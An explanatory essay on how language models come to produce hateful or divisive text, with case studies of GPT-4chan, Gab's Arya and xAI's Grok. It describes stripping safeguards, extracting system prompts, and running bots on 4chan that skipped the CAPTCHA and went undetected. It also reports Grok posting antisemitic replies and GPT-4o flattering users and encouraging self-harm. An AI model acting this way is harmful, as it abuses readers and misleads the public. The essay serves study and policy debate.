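# Language models built to spread hatred or division, and whether they can be stopped

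## How a language model comes to produce hate, and where it could be stopped

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and the companies behind the best-known chatbots train them to avoid racist abuse, threats and propaganda. But one programmer trained a model on posts from a hate forum (GPT-4chan, released in 2022). Companies have also offered chatbots with a built-in political slant, and a propaganda network has run its own copies of a model to fill fake news sites. Whether anyone could have stopped these models depends on how each one came to write what it did and who had a copy.

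### Predicting the next word

Suppose the text so far is "The meeting starts at". The model calculates a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) in its vocabulary. The probability is high for "noon" and "nine" and close to zero for "purple". The software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A large set of numbers, the *weights*, determines the probabilities. Anyone with the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

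Developers set the weights by training. In *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the scores the model gives to the words that actually come next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The algorithm does not distinguish good text from bad, so if the collection includes abuse, as any large sample of the internet does, the model learns to predict abuse too.

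*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It uses the same arithmetic as the original training but costs less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that declines requests for, say, racist jokes. They train it on sample answers, or have people rate its answers and then train it towards the highly rated ones. This training and the filters that check the model's inputs and outputs make up its *safeguards*.

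A company that runs a chatbot can also shape its answers with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions placed before whatever the user writes. Because the model predicts each word from all the text before it, these instructions can affect every answer without changing the weights.

### Three routes to hateful text

All of these tools work just as well for making a model produce hate. The quickest is the system prompt. An operator can take a few minutes to instruct a chatbot to belittle a minority or treat a conspiracy theory as settled fact, and can delete the instruction just as quickly.

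Fine-tuning a model on hateful or slanted text takes more work but lasts longer, because it changes the model's weights and any copy of them carries the slant. The effects can also extend beyond the subjects of the training text. An update to the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated topics.

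A person can also skip the hateful training and use an *unrestricted model*, a downloadable model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Such a model may have no slant of its own, but it will write a racist pamphlet if a user asks for one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

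Users can sometimes trick a model whose safeguards are still in place. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues collected from AI developers, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts get past the safeguards about half the time. But someone who wants abusive text in bulk has little reason to do this, because an unrestricted model will write it on the first request. A company can also watch for attempts on its own service and close the attacker's account.

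### Why developers cannot simply leave hate out

Filtering a model's pretraining data has worked for some dangers. Researchers who filtered out material on biological weapons got models that knew much less about the subject. Filtering out hateful text works badly as a way to stop a model from writing it, because a model's *capability* (what it is able to do) differs from its *propensity* (what it tends to do).

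A model that never saw specialised knowledge about pathogens cannot easily help someone work with one, but writing an insult takes only a target and ordinary vocabulary and grammar. Any model that can write a convincing letter of complaint has most of what it needs. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing experiments that filtering out whole fields of science can build durable safeguards into a model, while filtering for simple propensities such as toxicity does not. Bengio and colleagues more cautiously draw the same contrast between helping with weapons and writing offensive text. Developers can therefore use training to make a model much less likely to produce abuse, but they can do very little to remove its ability to do so, and further training can change the tendency again.

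A model with no grasp of hostility would also be useless for some work, such as detecting partisan contempt. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find hostile political posts on the social network X so that they could move those posts down people's feeds.

### Hate speech, incitement and speech that merely divides

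*Hate speech* attacks or degrades people for a characteristic such as their race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. *Incitement* urges an audience towards discrimination, hostility or violence. The two overlap, but a text can degrade a group without calling for any action, or call for violence in polite language. Courts in Europe, Britain and the United States set the legal limits quite differently.

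A much larger body of text sets groups against each other and breaks no law at all. It is the hardest of the three to define, and there are now numbers that show how hard. Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, collected more than 110,000 online texts in 22 languages and had annotators mark each one as polarised or not. Their guidelines named six rhetorical signs to look for, among them stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation and a lack of empathy. They then measured agreement, for most languages, with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

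κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The English texts scored 0.39, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 72% of them. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53%, since 37% of the texts ended up with the label "polarised". German scored 0.10 on a closely related measure, barely better than chance, and Khmer scored 0.83.

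One example from Naseem and colleagues is a remark by someone who had got a tan in Bodrum, a Turkish resort, and did not have to queue at the hospital. The remark contains no slur and names no group, but all three annotators confidently marked it as polarised because they read it as a dig at privileges that immigrants supposedly enjoy. The annotators split on another text, which asked whether readers agreed that new citizens should wait ten years before they could vote. Naseem and colleagues argue that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity rather than careless work, which seems right. A model could therefore produce many such remarks without triggering a filter that looks for slurs, and any stricter filter would have to decide disputed cases such as the question about new citizens.

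Piccardi and colleagues handled the problem with a checklist. They scored political posts on eight markers:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- social distance from the other side
- biased evaluation of politicised facts

A post counted as polarising if it showed at least four of the eight. That rule is workable for an experiment but would be odd as a law, because most of the eight describe opinions that people in a democracy are free to hold, and the threshold could have been set higher or lower.

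To study a text's effect on readers, rather than the text itself, researchers often measure *affective polarisation*, which is dislike of the opposing political side, as distinct from disagreement with its policies. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards supporters of the other party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues took readings before and after their experiment and compared people whose feeds they had changed with people whose feeds they had left alone. Without a comparison group, they could not have told whether a drop of a few degrees during an election campaign was due to what people had read.

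### Hosted models and copies that nobody can recall

A *hosted model* is one that people can reach only through its operator's website, app or interface. The weights stay on computers that the operator controls, so the operator can watch for misuse, ban customers, rewrite the system prompt or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the company's own service, which lets the company inspect the training texts.

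An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, copy, run and alter. OpenAI has released one too, gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of it a month from Hugging Face, the best-known *model hub* (a website where people publish and download models). Had testers found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it had no way to fix the copies already on other people's machines. Filters that the developer ships with the weights do not help much either, because anyone running the model can switch them off.

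The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing a model from a hub as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. More motivated users can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Speakers of small languages can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them, outside researchers can examine how it works, and users can keep confidential documents on their own computers. Closed weights do not guarantee control either, because someone could steal them, although there was no publicly confirmed case of this as of December 2025. A hosted model is also only as safe as its operator is willing to make it. If the company that runs a chatbot built the slant into it deliberately, the decision to remove the slant rests with the same company.

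Abusive text can be written by models far less capable than the best, and models that could write it fluently have been free to download for years. Open-weight models are now also close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

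### Six links between a model and its readers

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, January 2023) lists four requirements for using a language model in an *influence operation*, a coordinated and concealed effort to sway a public. Someone must build a capable model, and the propagandist must get access to it, distribute the text it produces, and have that text affect the people who read it. Each requirement gives somebody a chance to intervene. When a model's weights circulate freely, access involves three steps that different people can carry out: altering the model, publishing the altered copy, and running it. Counting those steps separately gives a chain of six links.

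| Link | What happens | Who holds a lever |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A developer pretrains a model and decides whether to publish the weights | The developer; governments that set conditions on release |
| Alteration | Someone fine-tunes the model or strips out its safeguards | Whoever does it; the developer, if the work runs through its own service or if it built the model to resist retraining |
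| Distribution | Someone publishes the altered copy | Model hubs such as Hugging Face |
| Running | A computer generates the text, under whatever system prompt the operator has written | The operator of a hosted model; *inference providers*, companies that run models for paying customers; on a private machine, only its owner |
| Posting | Someone puts the text in front of the public | Social media platforms and web hosts |
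| Audience | People read the text and it changes their feelings, or fails to | Platforms, through the ranking of feeds; schools and news organisations; readers themselves |

One company may control the first four levers for a hosted model, in which case it can stop the hateful output with a single decision. For an open-weight model, those levers may be split among a developer in one country, an anonymous hobbyist in another, a hub in a third and a customer who rents computers somewhere else. Casper and colleagues point out that supply chains like this make it difficult to say who is accountable for a harm.

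Blocking any one step in the chain is enough in principle, but the person responsible can often get around the block by downloading a different base model, using another hub or opening new accounts. The time available to act also differs between steps. A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, while a platform can remove a post at any point, though usually after some people have seen it. Goldstein and colleagues found no single measure that would remove the threat and recommended combining several.

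Later interventions depend partly on earlier ones. Investigators have often caught influence operations because many accounts pasted the same text, but a language model can word every post differently. Goldstein and colleagues therefore expected platforms to struggle to tell whether a campaign used a model unless AI developers helped them trace the text. A developer can help if the propagandist is a customer and the company keeps records of what its model wrote. If the propagandist runs a downloaded copy on private machines, the developer has no records to search.

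## GPT-4chan: a model trained on a hate forum and released to the public

In the spring of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned an open-weight model on posts from a hate forum and called the result GPT-4chan. He used it to write more than 30,000 posts on the same forum, then put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Hugging Face had to decide publicly, within days, what to do about them.

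### A public model and a public dataset

The forum was /pol/, short for "politically incorrect", a board on the anonymous message site 4chan where racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories are routine. Kilcher used a collection of posts that academics had published in 2020 to help others study the board. It covers three and a half years, from 2016 to 2019. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, gives the total as 134.5 million posts, and Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) gives it as 3.3 million threads.

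The base model was GPT-J, a raw text predictor with six billion weights, from the volunteer research group EleutherAI. Nobody had trained it to refuse anything, so Kilcher had no safeguards to remove. The project took about three months, according to The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine whose co-founder Andrey Kurenkov read the messages on Kilcher's public chat server.

A more powerful model, GPT-3, was available at the time, but only through OpenAI's service. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) records a Twitter remark to Kilcher from Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, that OpenAI would have banned him for trying this with GPT-3. EleutherAI, whose model Kilcher used, had no customer account that it could close.

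On the *GPT-4chan* model card, its documentation page on Hugging Face, Kilcher suggested that the model had a respectable use in detecting toxic text. The method compares the probability that GPT-4chan gives a sentence with the probability that the original GPT-J gives it. If GPT-4chan's probability is much higher, the sentence probably resembles what people write on /pol/. Kilcher reported promising first results. On the same card, he strongly advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits on its scope and duration.

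### Ten bots and a missing picture

4chan had the most direct control over what appeared on /pol/. It makes people solve a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that keeps out automated posters, but it also sold a $20 pass that let holders skip the puzzle. Input, a technology magazine, described the pass as the way around the CAPTCHA.

The first bot wrote about 1,500 posts in a day, or roughly one a minute. Kilcher added nine more, and together they wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours. The Next Web reports that the board normally gets around 150,000 posts a day, which is consistent with Kilcher's statement that the bots wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. According to Vee, users worked out what was happening after a few days, and Kilcher then adjusted the bots and ran them again. In total, the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts.

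Users noticed the bots because of their flag and how often they posted, not because of their writing. /pol/ shows a flag for each poster's country, and users wondered why someone from the Seychelles was posting in every thread. They started threads to identify the poster. Mellor reports that some suspected a government agent, and one reasoned that there were too many posts for a single person: "this is many, a team, and they are here for a reason". When some users suggested that the poster was a bot, others objected that it did not respond like one.

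Blank posts finally exposed the bots. People on /pol/ often post a picture with no words, so the model had learned to produce posts with no words, but the bots could not attach pictures. After Kilcher switched the bots off, users kept accusing each other of being bots. Kurenkov noticed that even those who had guessed correctly did not mention language models.

Anyone who posted less often and discarded the blank posts would have left neither clue. Kilcher later argued that 4chan blocks automated posters and had blocked him, but his bots wrote a tenth of the posts on its busiest board for a day.

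### Four days on Hugging Face

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. This gave the company its only chance to keep the weights out of circulation, at least on its own site. It was working on a way to restrict who could download a model, but it was not ready. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face later wrote in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on the model's page, that the company should have asked Kilcher to wait until it understood the trade-offs better.

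On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the project. He also released the model's weights, the code for running it on a server, and a website where anyone could try it. The model's Hugging Face page had its own demo box. Within hours Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, asked Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, on Twitter whether she knew about the model.

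On 6 June Cramer opened a discussion called *Decision to Post* on the model's page. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that after "a lot of internal debate" the company had decided to keep the model on two conditions. The model card and the video had to warn clearly about the model's problems, and the demo had to stay off so that the model would be no easier to use. Delangue called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought researchers could learn from testing such a model. He added that the company was now prioritizing its access gate.

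Turning off the demo stopped visitors from trying the model out of curiosity, but people could still download the file, as several commenters pointed out. One wrote that the greatest risk was that someone with the weights could automatically generate far more messages, and suggested disabling access until the gate was ready. Another noted that people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times.

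The gate came a few hours too late, because the Internet Archive already had a copy of the model. Its record of *GPT-4chan Model* (2022) dates the copy to 01:56 on 7 June, just before four in the morning in Paris if the time is in UTC. Later that day, Delangue announced that a first version of the gate was live and that the Paris team had started on it as soon as they woke up. One user then complained that they couldn't get the model even after clicking through the gate, and another replied with links to copies, including the one on the Internet Archive.

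That same day Delangue told Vice that Hugging Face had blocked all downloads. The Gradient counted more than 1,400 before the block.

A Hugging Face employee explained the reversal in the *Conditions for availability* discussion. The company had wanted to support open research, avoid spreading racist and sexist content that hurts people, and work with the developer. It first tried to agree on changes with Kilcher but ran out of time, and its concern about harm then outweighed its support for openness.

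Kilcher said he would accept any warnings, conditions or registration scheme Hugging Face wanted. The company nevertheless made the block indefinite, because it could not find a licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research. This was a sensible admission about the gating feature it had just built, since a gate can only record who users are and what they promise to do.

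Hugging Face also told Kilcher not to link to other copies from the page. He asked whether he could keep the existing link to the project's website if the website explained how to get the model, and the company said he could.

### The argument over harm

Oakden-Rayner objected to what Kilcher did with the model, not to training it on 4chan or testing it. In medicine, an ethics board has to approve an experiment on people, and the people have to agree to take part. Kilcher's bots had shown abusive posts to readers who knew nothing about the experiment, on a site that she described as full of teenagers. She also thought the weights should not be freely available to everyone. She pointed to medical datasets as a better approach, since researchers have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement to use them. One also requires a course in research ethics.

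Kilcher was working outside any institution, as Vee points out, so no ethics board had authority over him. "I'm a YouTuber and this is a prank and light-hearted trolling," Kilcher told Vice. But Kurenkov found that he had at first planned a paper about the bots as a kind of Turing test (a test of whether people can tell a machine from a person), and Kilcher offered researchers the logs of the bots' conversations.

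Kilcher challenged Oakden-Rayner to give "an actual, concrete instance of harm" from the public availability of the model's weights. The harm had to be one that nobody could cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words", and none of the critics produced an example.

The comparison with older models is the stronger part of this argument. GPT-J and the 4chan posts were both free to download, so a determined person with some skill could have rebuilt GPT-4chan after Hugging Face blocked it, but most people are not that determined. Kurenkov argued in The Gradient that Kilcher had saved others several steps, which would matter most to someone who could program but knew little about AI. Someone starting from GPT-J would have to fine-tune it first.

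GPT-4chan also produced abuse in response to harmless prompts. Cramer gave it tweets from her own feed four times, and three of the replies were objectionable. One consisted of a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Four attempts are enough to show that this could happen, but too few to estimate how often. Her figure of perhaps 20,000 toxic posts out of the 30,000 is only a guess.

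The demand for a documented victim is weaker. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it to happen. Another critic compared Kilcher to a polluter who asks for one named case of lung cancer. Harm spread thinly over many readers may be real even if nobody can trace a single case. Evidence of misuse also takes weeks or months to emerge, and by the fourth day there were already copies of GPT-4chan that Hugging Face could not remove.

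Some of the critics' claims were no better supported. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, wrote that it was "not impossible" that the bots had pushed somebody over the edge, but the same could be said of almost anything on /pol/. Kilcher replied to such worries that readers there see similar material all day and that a bot writing in the same style hardly changes their experience, but nobody measured whether the bots changed it.

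Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote about AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, was more concerned about the use of such models elsewhere and on a larger scale. He asked what a coordinated group could do if one person could write 30,000 comments in a few days. Kilcher answered that GPT-4chan was hard to steer and "very unsuitable for running targeted anything". He was probably right about a small model from 2022 that had learned only to continue threads, but later models follow instructions much better.

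The dispute had a cost for Oakden-Rayner, who received transphobic and other hateful messages. Kilcher condemned them.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, a computer scientist and a political scientist at Stanford, published a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. They wrote that Kilcher's decision did not meet "any test of reasonableness" and that his actions deserved censure. AI Business reported in *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* that the statement had 360 signatures by 5 July, from universities and from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Antonis Papasavva, first author of the dataset Kilcher had used, also signed it.

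The statement condemned the model's deployment, although AI Business described it as condemning the model's creation. Liang wrote on Twitter that there are "legitimate and scientifically valuable reasons" to train a model on toxic text, but that the deployment of GPT-4chan lacked them. Liang and Reich hoped to establish a norm where none existed. Vee doubted that there was a community to share such a norm, since a few hundred researchers with university and company jobs were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who used free tools and answered to nobody. She also asked why only Kilcher should be blamed, when others had collected the posts, built the models and run the site that hosted the result.

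### Was it "more truthful"?

Kilcher's most surprising claim was that GPT-4chan was "more truthful" than any other GPT model. He based it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about subjects on which many people believe something false. A typical one asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. (They pass through you.)

In the multiple-choice version, the tester looks up the probability the model gives each possible answer and counts the most likely one as its choice. A model that has learned from the internet will give a false answer a high probability if people often write that it is true, so the model may score worse than random guessing.

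GPT-J and GPT-3 did fall into the trap, as The Gradient explained, and both scored below random guessing. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than they did, answering 22.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.6% for random guessing. Over 817 questions, that is a difference of less than one question, so GPT-4chan did about as well as random guessing.

Kurenkov argues that fine-tuning on a narrower set of texts made the model forget some common misconceptions, so its answers became more random. He argues that fine-tuning GPT-J on meaningless strings of characters would have raised its score even further. Random answers can score higher on this test than answers based on common misconceptions, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model is more truthful.

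GPT-4chan also did better in the version of the test where models write their own answers. That version counts an answer as truthful if it contains nothing false, so a model could gain points by refusing to answer or by making a true remark about something else. In the benchmark's original tests, GPT-3 with a helpful prompt gave true answers 58% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A version of GPT-3 also marked the answers, and Kurenkov doubted that it could mark 4chan-style replies reliably.

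Kilcher told Vice that the results had exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks. Vee accepts this as a real contribution to research, and Delangue had given it as one reason for keeping the model on Hugging Face. The point is fair for TruthfulQA, but it is different from the claim that the model tells the truth more often. Kilcher could also have made it without the 30,000 posts on 4chan. He said he had published the weights so that others could reproduce his results, but he could have sent them to researchers who wrote to him, as he offered to do with the bots' logs. Kurenkov lists four earlier papers in which researchers used models to generate hate speech, mainly to improve detectors, and none of those researchers had released a model trained for the purpose.

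### What the block achieved, and where the copies went

The block made GPT-4chan unavailable on the site where most people would have looked for it. It also led Hugging Face to create its access gate, which developers now use for many other models. Hugging Face's notice, *Access to this model has been disabled*, was still in place in March 2025.

But users have put what appear to be complete copies back on Hugging Face. One was still listed in October 2025. Another user's copy was listed in September 2025 under a name that doesn't identify the model. Its main file is 24.2 gigabytes, about the right size for six billion weights at four bytes each. Kilcher had published digital fingerprints of the original files so that people could check their downloads, and a hub can use them to recognise an exact copy under any name.

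A file's fingerprint can't be used to identify a model once someone changes the weights. *ChanMalion*, another model on Hugging Face, is a half-and-half merge of a 4chan-trained GPT-J, apparently Kilcher's, with a different chatbot. Merging the two produces a new file with a new fingerprint, even though half of it came from a model that the site may already have blocked.

People have also trained successors, and at least two of these projects were still on Hugging Face in 2026. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, a developer called v2ray announced two models, with 8 billion and 24 billion weights, built on open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral. v2ray trained them mostly on 4chan posts from 2023 but left out /pol/. In May 2026 the inference provider Featherless AI was offering the larger one as *GPT4chan-24B* (2025).

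frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* is closer to the original. Its makers trained a version of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on more than two million /pol/ threads. They put the weights behind a gate and say they will approve only researchers, institutions and safety teams whose credentials they can verify, which is close to what Oakden-Rayner had asked for in 2022.

None of the accounts from 2022 describes a hate campaign run with a downloaded copy of GPT-4chan. The block explains little of this, since the file was easy to find elsewhere. There may have been little demand. v2ray's stated reason for training new models was that nobody had made a serious attempt at another for a long time after the original. The data and steadily improving base models were free throughout that time.

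## Chatbots run by companies: Gab's Arya, Grok and Uncensored AI

A company that hosts its own chatbot can change it or switch it off for everyone, whereas Hugging Face could block GPT-4chan but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Elon Musk's company xAI used this control in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok began to praise Hitler. Gab, a far-right social network, has the same control over its chatbot, Arya, and used it to make Arya cast doubt on the Holocaust.

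### Gab wrote the opinions into the instructions

Andrew Torba founded Gab in 2016, and it became a refuge for people banned from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. In a post in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Torba complained that every language model he had worked with had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview" (quoted in Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024, *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*).

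Many people on the far right believed in Tay's Law, which held that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist unless somebody censors it. The name comes from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. In 2016 users of 4chan's /pol/ board deliberately fed it abuse until it denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft switched it off within 16 hours of its release.

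Gab's chatbot is poor evidence for Tay's Law, since Gab spelled out the opinions it wanted. Gab AI opened in January 2024, and a month later it offered 91 characters, including Hitler, Donald Trump and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. WIRED gave the default character, Arya, prompts designed to make it reveal its instructions. The list that came back began "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated". Arya was also to oppose vaccines, believe that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged, and discuss the "great replacement" as a valid phenomenon. (The great replacement is a conspiracy theory in which elites deliberately replace white populations with immigrants.)

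A chatbot asked for its system prompt can invent one, so the list proves little by itself, but Arya's answers to ordinary questions matched it. Arya told WIRED that Trump had won in 2020 and that climate change was a scam. Torba did not dispute the list. He replied that his platform allows views that "dispute mainstream narratives on controversial subjects" and that "we have built something people want".

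The Hitler character denied the Holocaust, and so did a "sassy and offensive" character called Tay. Gab also offered left-wing characters that attacked Gab itself. One of them, Far-Left Helen, described Gab and Torba as part of a far-right extremist movement. Since Gab offered both Arya and Helen, each character's slant probably comes mostly from its instructions rather than from Gab retraining a model to express a single set of views.

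WIRED could not establish which model Gab used. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, an American advocacy group, states in *Gab AI* (2025) that Gab trained the model on posts from its own network, but concedes in the same article that there is no public information about the training. Outsiders therefore do not know which company to ask to intervene, or how much it could do. The developer of a hosted model could cut Gab off, while the developer of an open-weight model could only complain that Gab had broken its licence.

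It is unclear how many people use Gab AI. Torba claimed in early 2024 that it was gaining 100,000 users a week. When WIRED asked for evidence, he answered, "I'm the CEO of the company and I told you the number." A 2022 estimate put the whole Gab network at about 100,000 active users.

### Arya moves to X

On 12 July 2025 Gab began to let anyone on X summon its chatbot, Arya, by tagging it in a post. Grok had praised Hitler on X four days earlier. According to Combat Antisemitism Movement, another advocacy group, Torba called Grok's statements "glorious" and "true". In an email to Gab's users he presented Arya as a model that worked this way "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature".

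Arya's account was tagged 92,000 times in its first few weeks on X and wrote more than 56,000 replies, according to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate. The group puts the views at nine million, or about 160 per reply. Its tracking system for antisemitism, Jewish culture and Israel picked up one in four of the posts. That figure includes any post on those topics, hateful or not, so a neutral answer about Israeli politics would count. The group reproduces examples of Arya questioning the death toll of the Holocaust and repeating claims of Jewish control over the media, so some of the replies were clearly antisemitic, but nobody has measured what proportion.

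Gab could have stopped all this but did not want to. X could have suspended the account, but it let the bot run for at least the weeks covered by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's count. Gab's suppliers also have some power. Gab went offline for a time in 2018, after it emerged that the gunman who attacked Pittsburgh's Tree of Life synagogue had posted threats there. When the World Jewish Congress published a report on Gab's chatbots, Torba complained that someone was creating Gab accounts, posting threats of violence and then reporting them to "some of our business partners". The Daily Dot quotes him as calling this an operation to get Gab "further deplatformed". There is no public sign that any partner dropped Gab because of the chatbots.

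There is little evidence about the status of these chatbots in 2026. Surf Wiki's *Gab (social network)*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry stored in June 2026, describes the network as active and lists Arya among its products.

### Grok's instructions before July 2025

Unlike most chatbots, Grok replies with a public post when someone tags it on X. xAI runs Grok and owns X, so it controls both the model and the platform where these replies appear. Musk has promoted Grok since its launch in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning.

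By July 2025, xAI had already had trouble with Grok's instructions twice that year, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). In February, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

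In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball, animals or taxes. The phrase refers to the unfounded claim that South Africa sponsors or organises the killing of white farmers. Musk was promoting the claim at the time. In reply to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay, Grok called the claim "highly debated" but added that South African courts had described it as imagined.

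On 15 May xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. This explanation fits Grok's behaviour, since a system prompt can affect every answer, even one about baseball. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who also thought the prompt had been edited, because that is how someone would change a bot's answers very quickly without regard for side effects. Grok also gave a user what it presented as the altered text, but Platformer warns against trusting a chatbot's account of its own instructions.

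The replies had stopped by the next day. xAI never named the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and to prevent employees from changing them without review. That month, Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust.

### Sixteen hours in July

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". In June he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. Some users claimed in reply that second-hand smoke is harmless and that Michelle Obama is a man. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved "significantly".

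At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added lines to Grok's public system prompt, as The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The additions instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. Two months earlier, the prompt had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025).

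A second change followed on Monday 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. xAI said that an update to other code had accidentally brought back old instructions for handling posts on X. On Tuesday an account using the name Cindy Steinberg posted a cruel remark about children who had died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok connected the surname with anti-white activism and repeated an antisemitic catchphrase. When a user asked which twentieth-century historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why, it described stripping people of their rights and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

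In the explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI says it noticed the bad replies on Tuesday morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. That puts the shutdown at about three in the afternoon in California. If xAI meant morning there, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company noticed. That evening, a post from Grok's account said that xAI was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

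To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stopped. It blamed three lines. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to answer like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

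The mechanism is plausible, since a thread full of antisemitic jokes and an instruction to match the tone would strongly push a model towards writing another. Musk gave a shorter version of this explanation on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI's explanation does not account for everything. Engadget notes that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references when nobody had asked for them. The explanation also covers the worst 16 hours better than the days before them. *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*, from Agence Europe, reports that antisemitic tropes came to light over the weekend, before the Monday update. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* compared answers about Jewish people in Hollywood. An earlier answer included a warning that claims of "Jewish control" were tied to antisemitic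 myths, while one given after the update announced on 4 July included criticism of "Jewish executives" for "forced diversity". The questions were not the same, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A deliberate loosening and an unwanted result

No one has shown that xAI or Musk meant Grok to spread hatred. xAI took Grok offline, deleted posts and apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", none of which Gab has done for Arya.

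But xAI did mean to make Grok less cautious. It added the "politically incorrect" line to the public prompt on 6 July, and someone had already written the older line about not being afraid to offend. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). An operator may want a bot that is blunt about well-supported but unpopular facts, but the phrase "politically incorrect" also appears in a great deal of text by people who use it to excuse racism, and a model trained on that text may pick up more than the operator intended.

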